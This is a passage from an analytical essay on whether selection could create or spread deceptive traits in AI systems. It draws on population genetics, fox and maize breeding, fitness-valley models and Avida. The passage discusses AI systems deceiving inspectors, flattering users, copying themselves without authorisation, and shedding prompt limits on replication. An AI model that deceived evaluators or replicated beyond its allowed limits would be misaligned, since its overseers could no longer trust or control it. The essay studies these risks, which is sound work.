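The reply also defends the claim that breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which Müller and colleagues call "phenotypic" evaluation. Rare catastrophic failures are hard to find this way. If a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. Boudry repeats that breeders did not understand genetics either, but a breeder's mistake spreads slowly, over generations of animals, while a developer can run a million copies of a model at once. If each copy did one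 task, about ten would fail.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, which could lead to evolution even though it did not result from it. A system that learned during training to deceive might also gain leverage over people through deception, then use it to obtain the means to reproduce with heritable variation. In that case, the strategic trait would arise before uncontrolled evolution began.

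Boudry denies that trained systems deceive in the relevant sense. He argues that biological deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on how well it misleads anyone. That last claim would be false wherever users preferred a model that told them flattering falsehoods and developers built the next version from it. A strategic trait also does not have to serve a system's own survival.

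### Creating traits and spreading them

Much of the case for concern requires selection only to spread deception, not to create it. Hendrycks starts with a large population in which a few AI systems can deceive and most cannot. People are less likely to recognise those few as dangerous and switch them off, so the trait becomes more common. This is selection on standing variation, and if the trait gives a large advantage, it could spread in only a handful of generations. The objections about open-weight models and imperfect containment are also strongest when some systems already have the harmful trait.

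Selection has more to create in the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues predict, partly from experiments with very simple digital systems, that selfish replication will reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Some of these traits are simple to build. Tierra's parasites, for example, skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying themselves and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. They are good evidence that selection can produce exploitation without anyone intending it, but weak evidence about how long it would take to build an elaborate strategy. AutoML-Zero is better evidence that selection can build something intricate, though it belongs to the breeder scenario.

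To deceive an inspector under varying conditions, an AI system has to anticipate what the inspector will check, choose its answers accordingly and adjust when the checks change. If training has already supplied these abilities, selection only has to favour the systems that use them to spread. If it has not, the abilities would have to come mainly from learning, borrowed components or design for deception to develop quickly. The arguments both by Hendrycks and by Müller and colleagues therefore give stronger support to the claim that new strategic traits could soon become common in AI systems than to the claim that selection would build them.

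## The view that selection mainly favours traits already present

Selection may change what most AI systems are like even if it builds almost nothing new. If one system in 10,000 already deceives its evaluators, and they reward it for doing so, the trait can spread through copying alone. Someone who holds this view can accept that blind selection builds complex traits slowly and still worry about selection, because the danger comes from a type of system that exists at the start or is one small change away from an existing one.

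### Broken brakes and rare colonisers

A reader made this argument in reply to Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. The reader accepts that complex structures may need every condition on Yudkowsky's list, but objects that selection can have important results without producing new complex structures.

One example is the self-copying machine that loses its brake through a single mutation. Suppose a million machines have stopped copying themselves and one mutant has not. If the mutant's line doubles every generation, it will match the rest in number after 20 generations and make up 99.9 percent of the population after 30. The mutant is simpler than its ancestors because it has lost a part. Such losses usually arise more easily than gains, since many different errors will break a circuit and very few will build one.

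The reader's other example, which needs no mutation, is the economist Robin Hanson's description of space colonisers that burn through common resources in a race to spread. The reader argues that the colonisers might gain little complexity, but selection could ensure that a type that was very rare at the start eventually dominated the frontier. Whoever arrives first occupies the frontier, so the fastest spreaders end up there however few they were at the start.

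In his essay, Yudkowsky partly answers the first example by endorsing a proposal to encrypt the machines' copying instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole text. A mutation would then wreck the machine instead of disabling only its brake. Encryption works by preventing heritable variation, so it would not stop Hanson's colonisers, which differ from one another at the start.

An AI agent could have a brake on copying too, such as a line in its prompt that limits how many copies it may start. If one copy loses that line and passes on the shortened prompt, its descendants will multiply faster than the others, even though no complex trait has evolved. But the agent must already be able to copy itself, obtain computing power and keep running. The reader's argument helps explain how these abilities could become dangerous, but not how they arise.

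A rare type can also die out through bad luck. Yudkowsky uses the approximation that a new mutation's chance of taking over a population is about twice its fitness advantage, so a 3 percent advantage gives it a 6 percent chance. If 50 members carry the trait at the start, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of their lines succeeds. A trait that training has given to many AI systems at once is therefore much more likely to spread than one that has just arisen in a single copy.

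### Whether selection explains how traits arise

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains why a population contains some variants and not others, but not why an individual organism has the traits it has. Philosophers call this the negative view. Similarly, if an orchestra hires only violinists with perfect pitch, the auditions explain why everyone in the violin section has perfect pitch, but not how any of them came to have it.

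Another philosopher, Karen Neander, objected that the negative view overlooks cumulative selection, in which each round affects what new variation can produce in the next. Suppose a trait needs two mutations. The first is useful by itself, and the second arises in one copy in a million. While only one member of a population of a million carries the first mutation, a carrier of both will appear about once in a million generations. Once selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, a carrier of both will appear about once a generation. Selection made the combination a million times more likely to arise, even though it did not cause the second mutation.

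Neander and Sober disagreed less than the labels for their views suggest. According to Arthur, who sides with Neander, Sober agreed that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism by which random variation leads to adaptations. The remaining dispute is about individual organisms. Birch, in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, notes that even on the negative view, selection may explain why a type of trait arises in a population, but not why a particular organism has that trait. Nanay (2005), in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, argues that selection can explain this too when resources are limited.

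The question about populations matters more for AI systems, because a developer wants to know whether a population of honest systems will come to include deceptive ones. Cumulative selection could cause this on either philosopher's view.

### The progressive sieve

An outside observer may find it hard to tell which kind of selection has taken place. Neander's "progressive sieve", a stack of ever finer sieves, suggests testing whether the last stage alone would have given the same result.

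Suppose a developer puts 1,000 finished AI models through five audits, each of which repeats the previous one and adds harder questions. The fifth audit alone would pick the same models as all five in sequence, so the repeated rounds select models without improving them. If some of the models that pass do so by deceiving the auditors, they could already do this before the first audit. The process becomes cumulative if the developer makes altered copies of the survivors after each audit and tests those next. A model that passes the fifth audit might then have traits that none of the original 1,000 had.

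Arthur's calculations also show how little chance alone can produce, even in a large population. A billion random guesses would be enough to find a particular sequence of about six letters, and a billion times as many would be enough for only about twelve. Chance can therefore supply simple traits for selection to multiply, but hardly ever elaborate ones. If some AI systems can already deceive in elaborate ways before selection begins, that ability must have come from training, design or an earlier round of selection.

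### Tame foxes

Animal breeding shows how much selection can change a trait in tens of generations. In 1959 the Soviet zoologist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His team tested how each fox reacted to a human hand in its cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, roughly the tamest tenth became the parents of each new generation. Each generation took a year.

The foxes changed quickly. Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* reports that a pup called Ember wagged his tail at people in the fourth generation. By the sixth, about 2 percent of pups, which the researchers called the elite, licked their keeper's hand, rolled over for belly rubs and cried when people left. The elite share reached 10 percent in the seventh generation. *Domesticated red fox* (2020) reproduces figures from Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, that put the share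 at 18 percent by the tenth generation and 35 percent by the twentieth. It had risen to about 70 percent by the time one of the experiment's leaders described the work in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

But Belyaev's foxes came from captive stock. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced his 30 founding males and 100 founding females to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs from the island to start the Russian industry. All 24 experimental foxes in a later DNA study had Canadian ancestry in the female line, and in 2024 a University of Illinois team traced the spread of captive foxes around the world from the same island farms. The island's foxes were unusually friendly.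 Lord and colleagues found no record that the farmers deliberately bred for friendliness, but experts of the time associated docility with fertility. Belyaev also preferred exceptionally calm animals as founders.

Lord and colleagues conclude that the rapid change in behaviour came from selection on standing variation. They compare it with three other breeding programmes. In dogs, a change in nervousness took three generations when the founders already had the trait. Belyaev's experiment with rats that lived close to people produced significant changes within 13 generations. He also tried wild river otters, but few would breed in captivity, and he gave up. Selection on the otters barely began, so the attempt doesn't show how many generations tameness would have taken from a wild start.

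A trait observed during selection was not necessarily caused by it, as the foxes' appearance illustrates. Lord and colleagues report that floppy ears and spotted coats, which popular accounts describe as by-products of breeding for tameness, had both appeared on the Canadian farms before the experiment. Ears that were slow to stand up were hardly more common in the tame line (0.23 percent of foxes) than in the unselected one (0.17 percent).

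Selection produced heritable differences in how young foxes in the tame line develop socially. They stay playful and curious past the usual age, and the period in which they form social bonds has shifted. This looks more like a change in the timing of behaviour that young foxes already had than a new behaviour.

### The breeder's equation

For traits that vary by degree, breeders can predict the effect of one round of selection. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the formula, known as the breeder's equation:

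response = h² × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the whole population's average. Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, and which parents therefore pass on reliably. The response is how much the population's average changes in the next generation.

A maize experiment at the University of Illinois provides an example. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting for high and low oil and protein in the kernels, starting from a single variety. For most of the experiment, breeders kept about one ear in five. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports a heritability of 0.50 in the high-oil line over the first nine generations and an average gain of 2.2 grams of oil per kilogram of kernel in each. The chosen ears must therefore have averaged 4.4 grams more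 than the rest of their generation:

2.2 = 0.50 × 4.4

Since the original maize had about 47 grams of oil per kilogram, parents with 51.4 grams would have had offspring with 49.2. Half the parents' advantage disappeared because it came from soil, weather and other things that seeds do not carry. (Dudley's heritability is itself calculated from the observed gains, so the example illustrates the equation and does not test it.)

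If a trait's heritability is zero, even very strict selection will not change it. Suppose some copies of an AI model deceive people more than others only because their users type different requests. A developer who keeps the most honest copies will not make the next generation more honest, because the copies do not differ in anything they pass on.

The equation predicts only one generation ahead, because selection changes how common each gene variant is, and that changes the heritability. In Illinois, however, the high-oil line was still gaining 1.6 grams a generation between generations 59 and 100.

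### Beyond the original range

The original maize had 4 to 6 percent oil and 8 to 12 percent protein, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*. After 100 generations, the high lines had reached 20 percent oil and 32 percent protein, and the low lines had fallen to 1 percent oil and 4 percent protein. Dudley reports that by generation 61 the averages were already more extreme than those of any unselected maize. In China, breeders who started from a cross of 12 inbred lines raised oil content from 4.71 to 15.55 percent in only 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*.

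Selection did more than progressively filter existing plants, since no ear in 1896 had 20 percent oil. But most of the gene variants behind the change were already in the field, scattered among different plants. Sexual reproduction shuffles parents' variants into new combinations, a process called recombination, and selection kept the combinations with more oil.

Hill cites a study that found about 50 stretches of DNA affecting oil content in maize, none of which accounted for more than 0.3 of the 17 percentage points separating the high and low lines. Dudley reports an estimated frequency of about 0.20 for the high-oil variants in the original maize. If, for simplicity, each plant had one copy of each of 50 genes, a typical plant would carry 10 high-oil variants, and fewer than one in a thousand would carry 20 or more. The chance of finding all 50 in one plant would be about 1 in 10³⁵. Generations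 of selection and crossing could still bring all 50 together without any new mutations.

The original variation would eventually have run out. In the simplest model, which assumes very many genes of tiny effect, it can supply a total gain of 2Nₑ times the gain in an early generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how quickly a population loses variation by chance. Dudley reports that inbreeding had passed 0.8 in all the original lines by generation 70, which implies an Nₑ of no more than about 22. With an early gain of 2.2 grams of oil per kilogram per generation, the original variation could have added up to 97 grams per kilogram (44 × 2.2), but the high-oil line had gained about 177 by generation 100. The model is crude, but the gap is consistent with an analysis Hill cites, in which most of the response came from the original variation and some must have come from later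 mutations.

Selection would have been far slower if it had started with mutations alone. Hill estimates that new mutations add about 0.1 percentage points to heritability per generation. In a field of genetically identical maize, heritability would be about 0.001 after one generation. A selection differential of 4.4 grams would then yield a gain of 0.0044 grams, one five-hundredth of the early gain in Illinois. Heritability would take about 100 generations to reach 0.1, even if the population lost none of the new variants. Mutation does matter in long experiments. Researchers selected flour beetles for pupal weight over 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that new mutations best explained why the beetles remained so variable.

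Selective breeding in maize combined variants already present in 1896 into a new, high-oil plant, which complicates the view that selection mainly multiplies what is already there. AI developers can also combine existing variants, for instance by merging models, and might produce a system more persuasive than any they started with.

Oil content is also an easy trait to build, because the genes' effects essentially add up and each high-oil variant raises a plant's chance of selection on its own. Complex traits are harder to build. If an AI system needed four abilities to deceive an inspector, and three of them were useless without the fourth, selection would not favour them one at a time. But if each ability was useful for ordinary work, as planning and predicting what people will believe are, selection for ordinary work could produce all four before any system used them to deceive.

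### Where the three views part

The three views differ most clearly over the number of generations. Boudry expects a new drive to take thousands or millions, while Hendrycks expects AI systems to pass through that many quickly, and Müller and colleagues expect them to need fewer. If selection only multiplies an existing type, tens of generations may be enough. These estimates cover different tasks: spreading a tendency to deceive, strengthening it, and building it from nothing. The foxes and the maize provide figures for the first two. Figures for the third must come from populations that start without the trait.

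A second disagreement is over the source of variation. The slowness Yudkowsky describes depends on blind mutation, whereas Müller and colleagues expect learning, borrowing and redesign to produce much larger changes. Someone who thinks selection mainly spreads existing traits can agree with Müller and colleagues about where new traits come from, but will attribute them to the designer or the training process rather than to selection. If training produces deception, developers should look for it before they release a model, whereas if deception builds up over repeated rounds of modification and selection, they also have to keep checking the model's descendants.

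The views also differ in how accurately traits must be copied. Suppose each copy has a 99 percent chance of keeping a trait its parent had. Without selection, a line of descent has about a 90 percent chance of still having the trait after ten generations, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance after a thousand. Copying this reliable is good enough to spread an existing trait that has a clear advantage. It could be too unreliable to build a trait whose parts must survive for hundreds of generations while selection adds the rest, unless selection keeps removing the faulty copies. Hendrycks's looser requirement, that successive versions resemble each other, may therefore be enough only for spreading existing traits.

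The number of generations needed to build strategic deception matters much less if training has already produced it in some AI systems. If no system has the trait or anything close to it, the danger depends on how quickly new variation can supply the missing parts.

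## What determines how many generations a complex trait takes

Population genetics has formulas for how fast a trait spreads, how long a population waits for a new mutation, and how the waits add up when a trait has many parts. These formulas explain why estimates range from a dozen to hundreds of millions of generations.

### Spreading a type that already exists

The simplest case is a type that is already present and leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that the rest of the population leaves. Each generation multiplies its odds (the number of members with the trait divided by the number without it) by 1 + s. To go from 1 to 99 percent of the population, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is 9,801-fold. The spread therefore takes

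ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s) generations,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 20 percent advantage (s = 0.2) this is about 50 generations, and for a type that copies itself twice as fast as the rest (s = 1) it is 13. With a 3 percent advantage it is 311.

Starting from a much smaller share of the population adds relatively few generations. A type with a 20 percent advantage that starts as one member in a million takes 101 generations to reach 99 percent, only twice as long as one that starts at 1 percent. The rarer type makes up less than 1 percent of the population for half of that time, so a developer who inspected a hundred AI systems could easily miss it.

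A trait can spread at this stage even if copying is fairly unreliable. If a share m of the copies lose the trait, a rare type with advantage s still grows as long as (1 + s)(1 − m) is greater than 1. With a 20 percent advantage, it can grow even if one copy in ten loses the trait.

### Waiting for a new mutation

Yudkowsky approximates the chance that a new beneficial mutation spreads to the whole population as 2s. This holds only if the effective population size, Nₑ, equals the number of members, N. In general the chance is about 2s × Nₑ/N, according to the textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022).

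A mutation that succeeds takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. Going from one copy to all but one multiplies its odds by about N², and each generation multiplies them by 1 + s. The number of generations is therefore about ln(N²)/ln(1 + s), which is close to 2 ln(N)/s when s is small. With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, this gives 768 generations, which matches the figure in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, although that paper gives no population size.

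The wait for a successful mutation can be much longer than the time it takes to spread. If the mutation arises in a fraction U of copies each generation, the average wait is 1/(2NₑUs) generations. Suppose U is one in 100 million, about the error rate of DNA copying at a single base, and the mutation gives a 3 percent advantage. In a population of 100,000, the wait for a successful copy is about 17,000 generations. In a population of 100 million, the wait is only about 17 generations, but the mutation then takes about 1,200 to spread.

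These are averages, and chance makes individual populations differ widely. Over a period long enough for one success on average, 37 percent of populations will have none and 26 percent two or more. So if only one of several similar populations acquires a trait, that is weak evidence that this population was better at evolving.

Increasing population size also speeds up adaptation less once useful mutations become common. According to the chapter, mutations spread one at a time only if fewer than about one useful mutation arises per 100 generations. Above that rate, lineages with different useful mutations compete, and some of these mutations disappear. The speed of adaptation may then grow only with the logarithm of population size, so growing from one million members to ten million would raise it by about 17 percent.

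### Adding up many parts

For traits with many parts, Arthur gives formulas for the average number of rounds needed to find a string of L letters, drawn from an alphabet of b:

- random search: b^L
- ordered search: L/p − (L − 1)
- unordered search: (ln L + γ)/p

Here p is the chance that a wrong letter becomes right in one round, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The random search guesses the whole string again each round. The other two searches keep each correct letter, but the ordered search must find the letters in a fixed sequence.

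In the combination lock example, b is 26, L is 23 and every wrong wheel is spun again each round, so p is 1/26. The random search takes 26²³ rounds on average (about 3.5 × 10³²). The ordered search takes about 576, because each letter needs 26 tries on average, less a small correction for rounds in which several letters become correct together. The unordered search takes about 97, because any of the wrong wheels can become correct in any round.

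Doubling the string to 46 letters doubles the ordered search to 1,151 rounds, lengthens the unordered search only to about 115, and squares the number of rounds the random search needs. Extra parts therefore add a manageable number of rounds if selection rewards each part separately.

Arthur's formulas leave out the time each improvement takes to spread through a population, so a round in this model doesn't fully correspond to a generation. Suppose a trait has 23 parts that must arise in order, each with a 3 percent advantage and a mutation rate of one in 100 million. In a population of 100,000, each part takes about 17,000 generations to arise and 768 to spread, so the whole trait takes about 400,000 generations. In a population of 100 million, it would take fewer than 29,000 generations, because later parts can arise while earlier ones are still spreading.

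### The error threshold

Cumulative selection also requires that copying does not destroy correct parts faster than the search finds new ones. Arthur calls the highest tolerable rate of change in correct letters the error threshold, and derives it for a single string that changes over time:

- unordered search: μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))
- ordered search: b / ((b − 1)(L + 1))

The symbol μ stands for the chance that a wrong letter changes in a round, and it equals 1 for the lock. With 23 letters, the thresholds are about 0.18 percent per letter per round for the unordered search and 4.3 percent for the ordered one. Both are roughly inversely proportional to the number of letters, so a trait with ten times as many parts needs a copying error rate per part about one tenth as high.

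The ordered figure is too generous for predicting when the search will succeed. Arthur derives it from how long a correct string can hold together and leaves out how slowly the string grows. At that threshold, a string with its first ten letters right has a 35 percent chance of losing at least one in the next round and less than a 4 percent chance of gaining the eleventh. It would almost always lose correct letters long before it was complete.

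A population can tolerate more errors than a single string if selection discards the faulty copies. But selection can do this only if losing a part makes a copy less successful, which again depends on whether partial versions are useful.

### Parts that are useless until combined

With the lock, every correct letter brings a reward. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) modeled the case where only the finished trait raises fitness. Individuals with all the required mutations have fitness 1 + s, while those with only some of them have fitness 1 − δ. Biologists call the route to the trait a plateau if the partial versions are neutral (δ = 0) and a valley if they are harmful.

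When a trait needs two mutations, the first usually has to spread by chance to every member of a small population before the second arises. In a large population, the second can arise while the first is still rare, a process called stochastic tunnelling.

Tunnelling depends on a few lucky lineages. Most lineages with a neutral first mutation die out within a few generations. About one in T survives for T generations and grows to about T members, which gives the second mutation about T² opportunities. At each opportunity, the second mutation arises with probability μ and then escapes early extinction with probability of about s (their model has more random variation in offspring numbers, hence s instead of 2s). A lineage is therefore likely to succeed if T² reaches about 1/(μs), and the chance of lasting that long is about √(μs). Since Nμ new lineages start each generation, the expected wait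 is

1 / (Nμ√(μs)) generations.

If the first mutation is clearly harmful, its lineages rarely grow beyond 1/δ members, and the wait becomes

δ / (Nμ²s) generations.

Suppose each mutation arises in one copy in a million and the finished pair gives a 4 percent advantage. The expected waits, using separate formulas from the same paper for the smallest and largest populations where these do not apply, are roughly:

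| Population | First mutation neutral | First mutation harmful by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million generations | 250 million generations |
| 100,000 | 50,000 generations | 2.5 million generations |
| 100 million | 630 generations | 2,500 generations |

If each mutation instead gave a 4 percent advantage on its own, both would arise and spread through a population of 100,000 in about 1,700 generations.

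In the population of 100,000, requiring a third mutation lengthens the wait about 14-fold, to roughly 700,000 generations, if the partial versions are neutral. If they are harmful by 1 percent, it lengthens the wait 10,000-fold, to 25 billion generations. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory for two and three mutations against computer simulations, with 500 runs per setting, and found good agreement.

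In nature, the benefit of a large population is smaller than in the table, because species with large populations tend to have lower mutation rates. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, which draws on 2010 work by Michael Lynch and Adam Abegg, calculates that the two effects can cancel when the partial versions are neutral. When the partial versions are harmful, the species with the larger population may take more generations.

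### Slow on average, but sudden

A trait with a long average wait can still evolve suddenly. Draghi, Ogbunugafor and colleagues (2024) note in *Relaxed selection can speed the evolution of complex adaptations* that crossing times follow a roughly exponential distribution, because the population is waiting for a rare series of events that happens quickly once it starts. If the average wait is 50,000 generations, there is about a 10 percent chance of a crossing within the first 5,300. Someone who watched only the average member of the population would see little warning of a crossing.

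Draghi and colleagues also found that weaker selection can speed up the crossing of a valley with more than one harmful step. With three mutations, the wait is proportional to δ²/s, where δ is the harm of the partial versions and s is the benefit of the finished trait, so halving both halves the wait. In their simulations, a population spread across ten environments, each with its own valley, typically crossed more than four valleys in the time that a population in a single environment had about a 10 percent chance of crossing its only one. By the same logic, AI developers who tolerate slightly worse variants might reach combinations that stricter developers would miss.

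Exchanging parts between lineages, or recombination, can speed up or slow down the evolution of a complex trait. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little recombination can shorten the wait for a beneficial combination of mutations by up to several orders of magnitude, because it brings together mutations from different lineages. Frequent recombination separates them again, and if each mutation is substantially harmful on its own, the wait in a large population grows exponentially with population size.

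The distance from the starting point to the trait may matter even more. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) proved that when a search for a new genetic function must cross wide regions where selection gives no guidance, the search time often grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if a very large number of sequences would work. Running many independent searches from distant starting points does not avoid this exponential growth.

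A process called regeneration does solve the problem. If gene duplication, for example, keeps producing new starting sequences only a few mutations from a working one, the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the sequence length. Most attempts still drift away from the working sequence, but a few reach it. Developers who repeatedly modify the same AI model have a similar advantage if that model is already close to having the trait.

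### The dispute begun by Behe and Snoke

In 2004 the biochemist Michael Behe, a proponent of intelligent design, and the physicist David Snoke used a model of duplicated genes to argue that such waits are a serious obstacle to evolution. They considered protein features that need at least two new amino acids (the units that make up proteins) and give no benefit until all are in place. They concluded that a population would generally need at least a billion members for point mutations to establish such a feature within 100 million generations.

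Lynch replied in 2005 that this conclusion depended on unrealistic assumptions. In his model, a partly changed gene could still do its old job, so selection preserved it until the remaining change occurred. He calculated that moderately large populations could evolve features with several new amino acids within a million years.

*The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007) cites Behe and Snoke's paper for the claim that large populations can reach new fitness peaks through harmful intermediates, and Lynch's for the view that complex proteins require no new mechanism, but it proposes a new mechanism anyway. Cells sometimes make mistakes when they read a gene, so an organism with one of two required mutations may produce a few proteins with both changes. If those proteins help the organism, selection starts to favor the first mutation before the second has arisen.

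The argument continued over species with small populations. *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population*, published in 2015, argues that human-like populations would wait far too long for even short strings of specific mutations. It cites a calculation by the mathematicians Durrett and Schmidt, who reject Behe's conclusions, that an exact string of eight DNA letters would take 650 million years to appear. But they also calculated that the wait falls to 375,000 years if seven of the eight letters already match, and is shorter still if a near match is enough.

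Much of this dispute is about which targets count. Evolution takes much longer to produce one particular string than to produce any string that works. In Weissman and colleagues' model, if 100 different second mutations would each complete the trait, the wait is 100 times shorter than if only one would when the first mutation is harmful, and 10 times shorter when it is neutral. A long wait for an exact target is therefore poor evidence that some useful trait will take as long to evolve.

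### An estimate for the eye

The best-known estimate for a whole organ comes from the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, who calculated in 1994 that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a focusing lens in about 364,000 generations. In their sequence, the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows and a lens forms, with each change sharpening the image.

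Nilsson and Pelger divided the whole transformation into 1,829 changes of 1 percent each, in measurements such as length, width or protein density. Together these multiply to about 80 million (1.01¹⁸²⁹). They then used a form of the breeder's equation to estimate the change per generation:

0.5 (heritability) × 0.01 (intensity of selection) × 0.01 (variation) = 0.00005

The intensity of selection is the selection differential measured in standard deviations, and the variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average. If a trait changes by 0.005 percent per generation, changing it by a factor of 80 million takes ln(80 million)/0.00005, or about 364,000 generations. At one generation a year, that is less than half a million years.

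Nilsson and Pelger called this estimate pessimistic because they assumed weak selection and let only one feature change at a time. Traits have changed much faster in breeding experiments. The Illinois maize breeders at first raised oil content by nearly 5 percent of its original value per generation, over 900 times the estimated rate.

Other assumptions are more favourable to evolution. Every step improves vision, so the population never has to pass through a less fit form, and heritable variation never runs out. Why Evolution Is True's *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) recommends the model as based on reasonable assumptions about mutation rate, but the calculation doesn't include a mutation rate. Nilsson and Pelger also assumed that light-sensitive cells already existed, and did not estimate how long it would take to evolve the nerves and brain needed to interpret an image.

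The writer David Berlinski, a critic of Darwinism, objected that popular accounts had wrongly described the work as a computer simulation of evolution. The correction is fair, but it does not affect the arithmetic. The estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of generations are enough to reshape an eye if there is a smooth path along which selection rewards each step. It provides no evidence on how quickly selection could build a trait without such a path.

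### How much information selection can add

Another approach is to estimate how much information selection can add per generation, whatever the trait. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures this information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes compared with evolution without selection. Making one DNA letter certain when all four were equally likely takes two bits.

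Earlier theorists had argued that the gain per generation cannot exceed the cost of selection, C, a measure of how unequally members reproduce. If one member in eight produces all the offspring, C is three bits. Hledík and colleagues proved a much looser limit:

information gained per generation ≤ kNC

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

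Hledík and colleagues illustrate the difference with the human genome. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Selection would need 20 billion generations to specify a tenth of the genome, about 600 million bits, under the older limit, but only a million under the new one. They think it unlikely that human evolution was this efficient, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

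A population comes close to the new limit only when selection acts weakly on many parts at once. In one simulation, 40 members each had 1,000 genes, and each gene had two possible versions. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, although it made the better version of each gene only somewhat more common.

Strong selection on a few candidates is much less efficient. Suppose a developer makes eight blind variants of an AI model, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Each round can add at most three bits, so a trait that requires 300 bits would take at least 100 rounds. With 1,000 variants per round, it would take at least 30.

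The number of bits selection must supply depends on what the system can already do. If one in 1,000 unselected modifications of a model would make it deceive inspectors, selection needs to supply only about ten bits, which a single round with 1,000 variants could provide. The limit does not apply to information from training or deliberate design.

Copying errors also limit how much information a population can retain. Hledík and colleagues cite a result that, without recombination, a population of size N with an error rate of μ per part can maintain no more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is. For a population of 100,000, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits at an error rate of 1 percent and about a billion bits at DNA's error rate.

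### Why no single number exists

Boudry's figures of thousands and millions of generations could both be right, for different traits and populations. Even the example with two useless-until-combined mutations ranged from 630 generations to 250 million, with the same mutation rate and the same final advantage. To estimate the number for a particular trait, one would need to know:

- how many parts are missing at the start, and how common the existing ones are;
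- whether selection rewards, ignores or punishes the partial versions;
- how often new variation supplies a missing part, and how many alternatives would do the same job;
- how large the population is and how strong selection is;
- how reliably copies keep each part, and whether lineages can exchange parts.

The number of missing parts and how well partial versions survive and reproduce can matter far more than the strength of selection. In the population of 100,000, one more harmful step lengthened the wait 10,000-fold, while doubling the finished trait's advantage would only halve it. Biologists rarely know the intermediate steps by which a trait evolved in nature, but they can reconstruct them for digital organisms and for laboratory bacteria that evolved to use citrate, because the experimenters kept records or frozen samples of the ancestors.

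## How digital organisms evolved a complex logic function

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started with programs that could only copy themselves. The researchers then traced, mutation by mutation, how some descendants came to perform a logic function that usually depends on more than two dozen instructions.

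### How Avida works

The experiment ran on Avida, a software platform that the physicist Chris Adami and his students began building in the early 1990s. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that Adami took the idea from Tierra, the digital world in which parasites evolved. Adami saw the main difference as Avida's ability to reward programs for performing computations.

Each organism's genome is a circular list of instructions, which come in 26 types. A simulated processor carries them out in order unless an instruction makes it jump. Some instructions read or output numbers, some move numbers between storage locations, and others copy the genome. The ancestor in the 2003 experiment had 50 instructions: 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing.

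To reproduce, an organism sets aside memory, copies its genome into it one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as a new organism. Each copied instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of changing into another. Each copied genome also had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore carried 0.225 mutations on average. Avida introduces these mutations regardless of whether they help the organism.

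The organisms live on a grid with room for 3,600. A new organism goes into a random neighbouring cell or its parent's cell, and replaces whatever was there. Organisms that copy themselves faster therefore displace slower ones.

An organism can replicate faster by copying itself in fewer instructions or by obtaining more processor time. Avida gives extra time to organisms that perform any of nine logic functions, and the rewards multiply. If one function doubles an organism's speed and another quadruples it, an organism that performs both runs eight times as fast as one that performs neither. Repeating a function earns no additional time.

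### The EQU function

The hardest of the nine functions is EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings of binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, the correct output is 1001. Avida uses strings of 32 digits and rewards an organism only if all 32 output digits are right, so a random output has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being rewarded.

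Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic. It is called nand ("not and"), and it returns a 0 where both inputs have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function from it. EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any of the other eight. With X = 1100 and Y = 1010, they are:

1. X nand Y gives 0111.
2. That result nand Y gives 1101.
3. The first result nand X gives 1011.
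4. The second result nand the third gives 0110, which marks where X and Y differ.
5. The fourth result nand itself reverses every digit and gives 1001.

The program also has to keep X, Y and the intermediate results in the right places until it uses them. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand for EQU has 19 instructions, and it cannot copy itself. Five of the 19 are nand instructions, and the rest read the inputs, move results around and output the answer. An organism that performed the first four nand operations correctly but not the fifth would get no reward for EQU.

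### The 2003 experiment

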